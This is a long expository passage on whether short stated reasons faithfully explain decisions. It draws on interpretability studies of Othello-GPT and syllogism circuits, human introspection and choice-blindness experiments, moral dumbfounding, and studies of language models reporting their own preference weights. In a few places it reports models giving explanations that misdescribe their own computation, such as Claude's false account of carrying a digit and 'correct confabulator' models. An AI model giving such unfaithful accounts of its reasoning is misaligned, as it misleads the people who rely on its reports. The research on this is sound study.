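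People accept explanations like this all the time. They say that a driver stopped because the light was red, even though many thousands of cells in the eye and brain helped the driver see that, and hardly any of them made a difference alone.

"It flanks the disc on D6" passes all three tests. The disc's colour affected the prediction, since editing the network's representation of it changes the prediction. The reason is also short and counts in favour of the move, like the applicant's steady job in the first section. Unlike the job, which is stated in the applicant's file, the disc's colour isn't stated in the list of moves. The network had to compute it, and researchers had to look inside the network to confirm that it was represented there.

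Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top prediction changed. In the network trained on random legal moves, the squares that mattered most were the ones that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, including some far from the move. That network had learned from the choices of strong players, who consider the whole board. When it predicts a move, "it flanks D6" explains why the move is legal but not why the network prefers it to other legal moves. If that preference depends on dozens of squares, it may have no short reason.

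Even the first network has no reason to prefer C7 to other legal moves. It learned from random games, so it gives every legal move about the same probability. Some moves are legal along two lines. In those cases no single disc is decisive, as with the hiker who saw two forecasts, but either line would still be a good reason for the move.

### Late in the game

If Othello-GPT works out its moves from its representation of the board, that representation should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the network's provisional predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. The result was similar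 when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

They suggest that the network has shortcuts for the endgame. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so detecting that a square is empty and has certain discs around it may be enough. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such models may switch between tracking the state of the world and using shallow heuristics.

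If the network used only the shortcut, "it flanks D6" would describe the board correctly but fail the first test, as child obesity does in the sugar tax example.

But when Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 positions from the second half of the game, the average was 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the discs still influenced the moves. Nanda and colleagues propose that several circuits work in parallel, or that early layers make a rough prediction which later layers correct using the board. On either account, flanking is a reason for the move but not the only influence on it. A fuller answer would still be short, such as "the square was empty and surrounded, and the move flanks D6".

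The endgame shows that the network's reason for predicting a move cannot be inferred from the rules of Othello. A move can be legal because it flanks a disc, and the network can predict it for some other reason. Only an experiment on the network can show whether the two reasons match, and the late edits leave some doubt, because Nanda and colleagues report an average without separating out the positions in which the network computed the moves before the board.

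### Logical form against plausibility

In Othello, the rules about D6 all contribute to one result, and the moves depend on it. In syllogisms, logical form and plausibility can influence the answer separately, although only logical form should.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave models two premises and an unfinished conclusion: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right continuation is C, and the tempting wrong one is B, the middle term that links the premises. The researchers measured the logit of C minus the logit of B. All the problems had this same valid form, but some used random letters and others used words, with premises that were either true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal.") or partly false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond.").

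They worked out the mechanism mainly in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. With letters, it has these stages:

- Some early heads favour B, because the text already contains "A are B" and they tend to repeat earlier sequences.
- Other heads register that B has occurred twice.
- One head in layer 11 uses this information to suppress B.
- Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where it overtakes B.

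So even without real-world content, the model reaches the right answer by correcting a push towards the wrong one. C's lead shrank when Kim and colleagues averaged out the heads in this circuit, but the model performed as well as before when they averaged out all the other heads instead.

With words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true. Kim and colleagues then changed only the subject of the argument, for example by replacing "pilots" with another word, which does not affect whether the conclusion follows. The swap reduced C's lead by an average of 0.00 with letters (standard deviation 0.64) and 0.66 with words (standard deviation 1.27). Knowledge about the subject was evidently affecting the answer, though the wide spread means that in many problems the swap made little difference or even increased the lead.

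The ablations do not quite establish that content-based mechanisms drown out a formal circuit, which is how Beckmann and Queloz describe results like these. If the heads outside the circuit merely opposed it, removing them should have made C's lead larger than in the intact model, but on false premises the lead remained smaller. At least some of the removed heads must have supported the valid answer, either directly or by supplying information to the circuit. The subject swap is better evidence of interference. The safest conclusion is that form and content both affect the answer and that the circuit cannot always produce it alone.

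*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) suggests that the influences of plausibility and logic are at least partly separable. It tested ways of adjusting a model's activations while the model worked on syllogisms, and the adjustments reduced the effect of plausibility and improved accuracy on formal reasoning. If the model had only a single judgment of whether an argument is good, it would be hard to weaken the influence of content and also improve the logic.

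The size of the effect varies between models. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B correctly completed 100% of the letter problems, 81% of the problems with true premises and 70% of the problems with false ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 100%, 99% and 90%. But Pythia-1B did better with false premises (43%) than with true ones (31%), so plausibility does not explain every difference.

### Belief bias in people

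In 1983, the psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard described a similar effect in people, called belief bias. When people judge whether a conclusion follows, they are influenced by whether they believe it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) discusses their work and reports that most of the language models it tested also have a belief bias, doing better on problems where logic agreed with intuition.

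*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models. On syllogisms, both tended to judge a conclusion's validity by whether it fitted what they knew about the world. On a simpler inference task, both were highly accurate and the content mattered much less. This suggests that plausibility has the most influence when the logic is hard to follow, which is also when a listener would most want to know whether someone had followed the logic.

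The similarity in behaviour doesn't show that people have anything like GPT-2's suppression head. The tasks also differ, since Kim and colleagues asked for a missing word rather than a judgement of validity.

### When logic and plausibility agree

The conflict is easiest to see when the conclusion is valid but hard to believe. Explaining an answer is harder when both influences favour it. Suppose someone correctly judges that "all men are mortal" follows from "all men are humans" and "all humans are mortal". They might have reached that judgement in any of the following ways. The numbers are invented, and everything else counts slightly against "valid".

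| | Either is enough | Logic is decisive | Plausibility is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Plausible conclusion | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Everything else | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Lead of "valid" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lead without logical form | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead without plausibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In each case the person could say "it follows from the premises". That reason passes all three tests because it is short, supports the verdict and had some influence. But in the last column it made no difference to the outcome. The person would have called the argument valid even without the influence of its logical form, and would have rejected it if the conclusion had been hard to believe.

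So a statable reason can be true and still mislead. Someone who hears "it follows from the premises" will expect the same verdict on the argument about blond pilots, which has the same form, but in the last column that expectation would be wrong. The person who gave the reason left out plausibility, which is an improper factor because it has no bearing on validity. It is as easy to overlook here as one improper factor among many in a loan score. A more candid answer would be "it follows, but I was also influenced by finding it believable."

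The verdict alone doesn't show which column is right. A researcher can keep the form and change the words, as Kim and colleagues did, or keep a believable conclusion and break the logic: "All men are mortal. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are humans." Someone who also accepts that argument probably relied on plausibility. These checks show how a person or model tends to judge, which is good but indirect evidence about the original verdict. For a model, a researcher can also return to the original problem and ablate each mechanism in turn.

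### A motley mix of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz think that a "motley mix" of mechanisms like this one is normal in language models and weakens the case for trusting them. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model develops for a task, so it develops many, which operate in parallel. Some embody a general principle, while others are shortcuts or memorised text. Othello-GPT, for example, combines its rules about discs with "clock neurons", which respond to how far the game has gone and favour squares that are more often legal later on. No central mechanism seems to determine which of a model's mechanisms should prevail.

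Their argument about trust starts from the expectation that someone who understands a subject relies on a few principles that cover many cases, so success in familiar cases is a reason to expect success in new ones. With a motley mix, good performance doesn't reveal whether a principle or a collection of shortcuts produced it. Even if researchers find a mechanism that embodies the principle, other mechanisms may override it in the next case. The same problem affects the reason "it follows from the premises". A listener can normally use a reason to predict what will happen when the details change, but a mixture makes that prediction unreliable even if the reason did help produce the answer.

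As systematic evidence for the mix, Beckmann and Queloz cite *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines how sharply a model's average prediction error rises when its weights are shifted in a given direction. The average curves upwards if many inputs depend on that direction and hardly moves if only a few do. The researchers removed the flattest directions, where the error rises least, from three layers of OLMo-2 7B and tested what the model could still do.

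| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage was sometimes very specific. In one problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The model wrote out the same steps and reached the same three numbers before and after the edit, but it added them up to 260 before and 220 after. The written reasons were equally good both times, but the answer depended on something they did not describe. The model mostly retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, while its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

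These results support the claim that a model's abilities rest on very different kinds of mechanism, but they do not show that the fragile ones are shallow. Flatness measures how few inputs depend on a direction, so an exact procedure with a narrow use would look the same as a memorised answer. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this for arithmetic, where the Clock could be such a procedure. The scores are also averages over whole sets of problems, so they do not show which mechanism produced a particular answer. A model with belief bias could still score highly on logical reasoning unless the test includes valid conclusions that are hard to believe.

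Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that we trust people even though human minds also use competing heuristics. They answer that people earn this trust because they can notice a heuristic, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases.

The answer is only partly convincing. Belief bias is evidence that people often fail to override a heuristic, even when asked to judge only the logic. Models also have some checks of this kind, since GPT-2's suppression head corrects a misleading tendency. But that head deals only with a repeated term, while a person who has learned about belief bias can deliberately replace an argument's words with letters and judge it again. People therefore seem to have a more general way to correct themselves, but a listener still needs to know whether they used it in a given case.

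A model that writes out its reasoning could also replace the words with letters, and anyone could see this step in what it wrote. But as the sheep problem shows, its final answer might still depend on a step it did not write down.

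## Reporting the weights behind a choice

Someone who says "it follows from the premises" names one influence on their judgement without saying how much it counted compared with plausibility. A fuller report would say how much each influence counted. Such reports are easiest to check when the options differ in known ways, like two flats with different rents, sizes and locations. A feature's *attribute weight* is how much it counts in a choice. Researchers can estimate the weights from a long series of choices, ask the decider to state them, and compare the two sets of numbers. If they match, the decider has given a *faithful report*, a statement about its own decision that matches its behaviour.

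### Guessing at one's own causes

Many psychologists have doubted that people can report the weights behind their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind and giving that as the cause. They are sometimes right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

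In one demonstration, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

A shopper who praised the knit of the right-most pair gave a short reason of the right kind, but the knit cannot have made the difference, because all four pairs had the same knit. Position did make a difference, but it is not evidence of quality. So the preference for one pair over another had no statable reason, and the experiment is a harsh test because any reason a shopper gave had to be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

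Another study in the same paper, by Nisbett and Bellows, tested choices for which good reasons were available. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as academically excellent, as having spilled coffee during the interview or as having been in a car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such factors would influence them.

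The table gives correlations, which are 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same common belief about what makes people seem intelligent. They therefore propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

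That standard is a good one, but the study applied it only to groups. The "actual effects" were differences between the average ratings of readers who saw different files, so nobody could check whether a particular reader had described her own weights correctly. Each correlation is also based on only five factors.

Nisbett and Wilson found one body of research in which people reported their own weights fairly accurately. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much they relied on various indicators, and in nearly all the studies their statements at least partly matched the weights fitted to their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that these professionals had learned rules about what should count, and could recite the rules without observing their own thinking.

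### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In the stockings experiment, the researchers could see a bias across the whole group but could not tell which shoppers it had affected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individual reports that had to be wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

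Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including every later sign of detection raised the figure to no more than 26%. The reasons people gave for faces they had rejected were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, which cannot have influenced the choice. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example saying that she was smiling, while holding a picture of a solemn one.

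The researchers called this effect *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought no research programme had taken up.

The effect also occurs with written material. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. The justification page sometimes showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one, and participants detected 9% of 200 swaps. Wu also tested fifteen language models by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, but their original choice and reasons were still visible in the conversation. When the original reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from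 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still detected nearly every false statement. Models were more likely to accept the false statement if their original preference had been weak.

Choice blindness shows that people can produce a convincing reason without having acted on it, but not that they usually do. In a swapped trial, the truth about the original choice conflicts with what the participant is holding, while in an ordinary trial the two agree. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical view that invented reasons are the norm, but only as a possibility. Testing that view requires comparing people's reports with choices they really made.

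### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Of the 1,144 people in their experiments, about 720 made choices and the rest acted as observers. In the main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options, with a table listing nine attributes of each. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

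The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing but did not warn them that they would have to describe it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a 100-point scale.

To find the weights that people had actually used, the researchers fitted several models to each person's choices. One was a weighted sum: multiply each attribute by its weight, add up the results, and choose the option with the higher total. The others allowed for three shortcuts, which people can combine:

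- using one attribute and ignoring the rest;
- giving every attribute that matters the same weight;
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much.

Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies assumed that everyone did, so they may have misjudged people who took shortcuts and described those shortcuts correctly.

The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. Morris and colleagues had described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher correlation.

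However, about half the participants in the two studies of homes used a single attribute. They could get a correlation close to 1 by naming it, and most did. Their choices had an obvious decisive factor, so these choices are weak evidence about decisions with many small contributions. In the film study, only about 15% used a single attribute. Without the single-attribute participants, the average correlations for the three studies were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

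So people who combined several attributes could also report their weights well, at least for homes. Reports may get worse when choices are less simple, which could explain part of the lower figure for films. But the number of people who chose on a single attribute cannot explain all of it, because even those who used several attributes reported their weights less accurately for films than for homes.

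Comparing the participants with the observers is a test like the one Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices, estimated the weights behind them, and received a bonus for accuracy. The participants' own reports were still more accurate, by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers scored about 0.63 and 0.32. These observers were harder to beat than those in the job-applicant study, who had only a general description.

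Morris and colleagues think that introspection is the most likely explanation for the advantage, but they do not claim to have proved it. A participant might instead know from past experience that they hate small homes, and infer the weight from that. Two findings count against this alternative. People with more experience of such choices did not give more accurate reports, and observers did no better when their background was similar to the participant's.

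People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35%, 36% and 47% of participants in the three studies identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. People can still give their main reasons when they get this wrong. A tenant who says that size and traffic mattered most has done so, even if they are wrong about whether they compared exact sizes or only noted which home was bigger.

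The accuracy of people's reports varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics measured reliably predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. A listener therefore cannot use a speaker's sense of their own insight to decide whether to believe their report.

When a person's report disagrees with a weight fitted to their choices, the fitted weight may be wrong. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined what people reward in AI responses and randomly split each person's data into two halves. The reasons people reported were fairly similar in both halves, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. The weights fitted to their choices were far less stable, and simulations that reproduced this instability gave correlations of only 0.006 to 0.044. Reports and fitted weights would therefore match poorly even if every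 report were true. Stable reports can still be false, because people can repeat the same mistaken theory about themselves. Morris and colleagues asked for 100 choices because their simulations had shown that they needed many to measure one person's weights.

### One choice between two hotels

A set of weights describes how someone tends to choose. To understand a particular choice, a listener also needs to know how the options differed.

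Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, had a language model choose on behalf of fictional characters, and one of their prompts describes the two hotels below. In their rule, the contribution of an attribute to A's lead is

weight × (A's value − B's value) / (highest possible value − lowest possible value).

The weights and ranges here are invented. A negative weight means the character prefers less of something. This character likes noise, which is possible because the researchers drew their characters' preferences at random.

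| Attribute | Hotel A | Hotel B | Difference as a share of the range | Actual weight | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre (miles) | 2.8 | 4.9 | −0.21 | −60 | +12.6 |
| Room size (square feet) | 458 | 428 | +0.10 | +50 | +5.0 |
| Guest rating (stars) | 4.0 | 3.1 | +0.30 | +40 | +12.0 |
| Noise (decibels) | 37 | 46 | −0.20 | +70 | −14.0 |
| Age of building (years) | 0 | 2 | −0.04 | −100 | +4.0 |
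| Total | | | | | +19.6 |

The character chooses A. Age has the largest weight but contributes least to the choice, because the hotels are almost equally new. "I care most about the age of the building" would be true of the character but would explain this choice poorly. A better explanation is "A is closer to the centre and has a better rating, and together these outweighed its being too quiet."

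That explanation passes all three tests for a statable reason, although no single factor decided the choice. A would still have led by 7.0 if the hotels had been equally far from the centre, and by 7.6 if their ratings had been equal. B would have won, by 5.0, only if both differences had disappeared. The decision with 200 equal factors in the first section also had no decisive factor, but none of its factors stood out enough for the decider to mention. When options have five attributes, a full explanation of the choice is usually short enough to give.

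A listener can also learn things from the weights that are not in the sentence. With them, a hotel manager who thinks the rating is wrong can work out that correcting it would not have changed the outcome. The manager could also predict the same character's choice between two other hotels.

These benefits depend on more than a high correlation. Suppose the character reports slightly different weights:

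| Attribute | Actual weight | Reported weight | Contribution according to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | −60 | −30 | +6.3 |
| Room size | +50 | +60 | +6.0 |
| Guest rating | +40 | +10 | +3.0 |
| Noise | +70 | +100 | −20.0 |
| Age of building | −100 | −90 | +3.6 |
| Total | | | −1.1 |

The correlation between the actual and reported weights is about 0.95, higher than the average in any of the studies by Morris and colleagues. But going by the reported weights, the character should have chosen B. The report is most accurate about age, which hardly differed between the hotels, and understates the weights of the two attributes that most favoured A. A correlation of 0.80 therefore means that someone has a good general idea of their own priorities, but not that they can correctly explain each choice, especially a close one.

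### Asking language models

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested eight versions of four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, on choices between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and durability, rated low, medium or high, and each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. For each choice, the model picked an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

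The researchers fitted weights to each model's earlier choices and calculated each attribute's contribution much as in the hotel example. The fitted weights correctly predicted about 80% of new choices. According to these weights, the attribute the model named was the largest contributor only about 61% of the time. This figure ranged from 37% when GPT-5-nano chose software without reasoning first to 85% when GPT-5-mini chose policies after reasoning.

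The fitted weights got about one choice in five wrong, so some mismatches occur because the weights pick out the wrong attribute, not because the report is false. In the hotel example, distance contributed 12.6 and rating 12.0, so a tiny error in the weights would change which came first. The models also rarely gave obviously bad answers. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named that attribute less than 1% of the time.

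A model might choose sensibly and name a sensible attribute without access to its own weights, much as the readers and observers agreed about what makes an applicant seem intelligent. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, dealt with this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 agents who each made one kind of choice, such as one named after Macbeth who chose between flats. For each agent they drew five attribute weights at random between −100 and +100, so an agent was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

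The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, on 50 choices by each agent. Each choice followed the weighted sum exactly, but the weights never appeared in the training examples. After training, the models' new choices closely followed the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

In separate conversations, where they could not see their earlier choices, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense and general knowledge cannot explain the trained models' accuracy. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

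Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models further on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models had never seen a correct report for the agents in the test, so they could not have memorised the answers.

The improvement also carried over to choices for 100 agents whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, had to rely on its existing ideas about what he would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is useful evidence that the training did more than teach facts about particular agents, but weaker evidence that the models have access to their own weights, because common sense could guide both the choice and the report.

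Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose by certain weights might also have given it a separate tendency to state those weights. In that case, its reports would not depend on how it makes its choices.

### Accurate reports and their causes

Atkinson and colleagues call a report *faithful* if it matches the behaviour and *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes. They reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both.

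A report can be faithful without being grounded. The readers who correctly said how academic success had influenced their ratings of intelligence may have been repeating a common belief, as Nisbett and Wilson thought. Atkinson and colleagues call a model whose reports are faithful but not grounded a "correct confabulator".

The three tests for a statable reason do not require grounding. A lucky guess can pass them if the reason it states was at work. Grounding matters when the process changes. Suppose further training makes the hotel character hate noise, and the weight on noise falls from +70 to −70. A grounded report should change too, but a report that the model learned separately may stay at +70 and become false, with no warning to the listener. Claude's false report that it had "carried the 1" had a similar cause, since Claude had learned to do the calculation separately from learning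 to describe it.

To study the difference, the researchers trained open models from the Qwen3 family on the choices of 100 characters with random weights, as Plunkett and colleagues had done, and never trained them to report. All the models learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. After more careful tuning, it first learned to choose and later learned to report:

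| | Training step 1,000 | Training step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of choices with intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of reports with choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model could act on preferences it could hardly describe. By step 3,000, its choices were only slightly better, but its reports had become about as accurate as people's reports about homes. In Google's Gemma-4 models, either the two abilities improved together or the reports stayed poor, so this delay is not a general rule.

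The researchers suspected that where the preferences sat in the network affected whether the model could report them faithfully. A report can use information only if it becomes available early enough for the parts of the network that put it into words. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports were not faithful when training could change all 40 layers, but they became much more faithful when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only the later layers did not help.

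They then looked for a way to recognise a grounded report without checking whether it was true. They trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on top of each of the two versions in the table, for one new character at a time, which produced 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well for the same character, but only the one built on the later version reported faithfully.

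The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. They did this by turning the adapter up from zero in small steps and tracing the change in the output back to each part. They then compared each model's two lists of scores, using a measure that equals 1 when the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 when the lists are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the others.

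In the faithful models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the unfaithful models, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The information behind the choices apparently came too late in the network to inform the reports.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly, keeping only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switching off the rest, and testing the model on the other task. Recovering the same share of the adapter's effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in faithful models than in unfaithful ones. This is good evidence that the faithful models' choices and reports share a cause.

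The test cannot yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Scores varied widely and the two groups overlapped, so a low score is weak evidence that a model's report is ungrounded. The comparison is also confounded, because every faithful model was built on the version with more training, and the extra training might have raised the similarity for some other reason. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the earlier version, whose reports were accurate for some characters but not for others. Higher similarity went with more accurate reports, but the correlation was only about 0.20, and the margin of error extended almost to zero.

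### Attributes that someone else chose

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which attributes people could report on. Someone explaining a real choice has to come up with the list, and may leave out an influence that never occurred to them. Scales for rating the knit, weave and sheerness would not have helped the shoppers who preferred the right-most stockings to report the effect of position. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't set out in a table. They also warn that people may not want to know, or to admit, that a social bias has influenced them. An accurate report about nine acceptable attributes is therefore little reassurance that no improper factor affected the choice.

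Researchers who model decisions outside the laboratory, such as those of magistrates, also have to decide which attributes to include. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that real options usually differ in many ways at once, so choices alone often don't reveal which differences mattered. Their method finds a small set of meaningful attributes, describes in words the weights it has inferred for a person, and lets that person correct them. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the corrections improved predictions of choices that had not been used to infer the weights, so people evidently knew something about their preferences that the method had not learned from their choices.

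The number of attributes was also small, and in the training studies a weighted sum was the correct rule by design, so a list of five weights completely described how the model was supposed to choose. But real preferences can depend on combinations of attributes. Someone may care about noise only if the bedroom faces the street, which no single weight for noise can express. Five attributes have 10 pairs, while 40 have 780, so a complete report could soon become too long to be useful, even if the decider knew everything in it.

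An accurate report about attributes also does not describe the neurons that weigh them. A model could combine five facts about a hotel through thousands of small contributions and still report the five weights correctly. The explanation can leave out those contributions without being false, as with the disc on D6 in Othello.

But this holds only if the attributes in the report cover everything that influenced the choice. Atkinson and colleagues required the model to report exactly five numbers, one for each attribute in the prompt, and discarded any answer that added a sixth. If the order of the two hotels had also influenced the choice, the model could not have reported it.

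## Moral intuitions that people cannot explain

A person may be certain of a moral judgment without being able to name anything that supports it. Psychologists call this *moral dumbfounding*. The people who chose between homes had nine attributes in front of them when they described their choices, but someone making a moral judgment usually has no such list.

### Julie and Mark

The best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college. One night, in a cabin near a beach in France, they decide that it would be interesting to have sex. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The question is whether it was OK for them to have sex.

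In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) studied roughly 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students judged a story about cannibalism and another about Heinz, who can save his wife only by stealing. The researchers also invited them to drink juice into which someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their soul after death. They expected the students to reason about Heinz, but to reject the other acts strongly without being able to say why.

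An interviewer argued with anyone who condemned Julie and Mark. He reminded students who mentioned inbreeding that the pair had used two forms of contraception, and told those who mentioned emotional harm that none had occurred. The share who said the act was OK rose from 20% to 32% by the end. Many of the others eventually said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers defined dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

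The rate of dumbfounding is lower than the remaining 68%, though some writers use that figure. It includes anyone who still had a reason at the end.

In 2001 Haidt used the study to argue that moral judgments typically come from a quick intuition, in this case revulsion, and that people look for reasons only afterwards. His argument extends to morality what Nisbett and Wilson had said about choosing stockings. If Haidt is right, "inbreeding" fails the first test for a statable reason, as child obesity did in the sugar tax example, because people keep their verdict after the interviewer refutes it.

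But a person can reasonably keep a verdict after losing a reason that did influence it. In decision A in the first section, "yes" would still have led if any 23 of the factors supporting it were removed. Someone who condemns an act because of many weak considerations might name three of them, hear the interviewer refute all three, and sensibly still condemn it. To the interviewer, this person would look just like someone who never had a reason.

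### Reasons that people had and withdrew

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people simply didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to keeping the secret, but 25 to the claim that sex would not harm the relationship and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences.

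They then interviewed 28 other students, following the original method fairly closely. Of these, 21 condemned the act, and none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds. The average number of reasons they chose from a list of five fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. The students looked dumbfounded, but all 21 also said they could not believe the siblings and those close to them would escape bad consequences.

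When the researchers pointed out this contradiction to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. Some had withdrawn reasons that the counterargument did not address. The risk of harm is still a reason to judge an act wrong even if no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

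In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason for their judgment. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks and excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. Of the 14 who remained, four had condemned Julie and Mark. When the researchers interviewed these four, one changed her verdict, one changed her general principle, and one explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded person out of the original 53.

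Disgust also mattered less than Haidt's account would suggest. It predicted condemnation on its own, but not once the researchers accounted for whether people believed the relationship would survive unharmed. The sample was small, though, and the direction of influence is unclear. People may expect harm because they have already decided the act is wrong, a possibility that Royzman and colleagues accept. In that case the expectation of harm would be another result of the verdict, and would fail the first test.

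### Endorsing a reason and judging for it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues make a related objection in *Reasons or Rationalisations*. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. A friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" Pat had decided before hearing this reason, so it would be a mistake to infer from the reply that the crowd influenced the decision. Royzman and colleagues may have made the same mistake by assuming that anyone who endorsed a principle had based their judgment on it.

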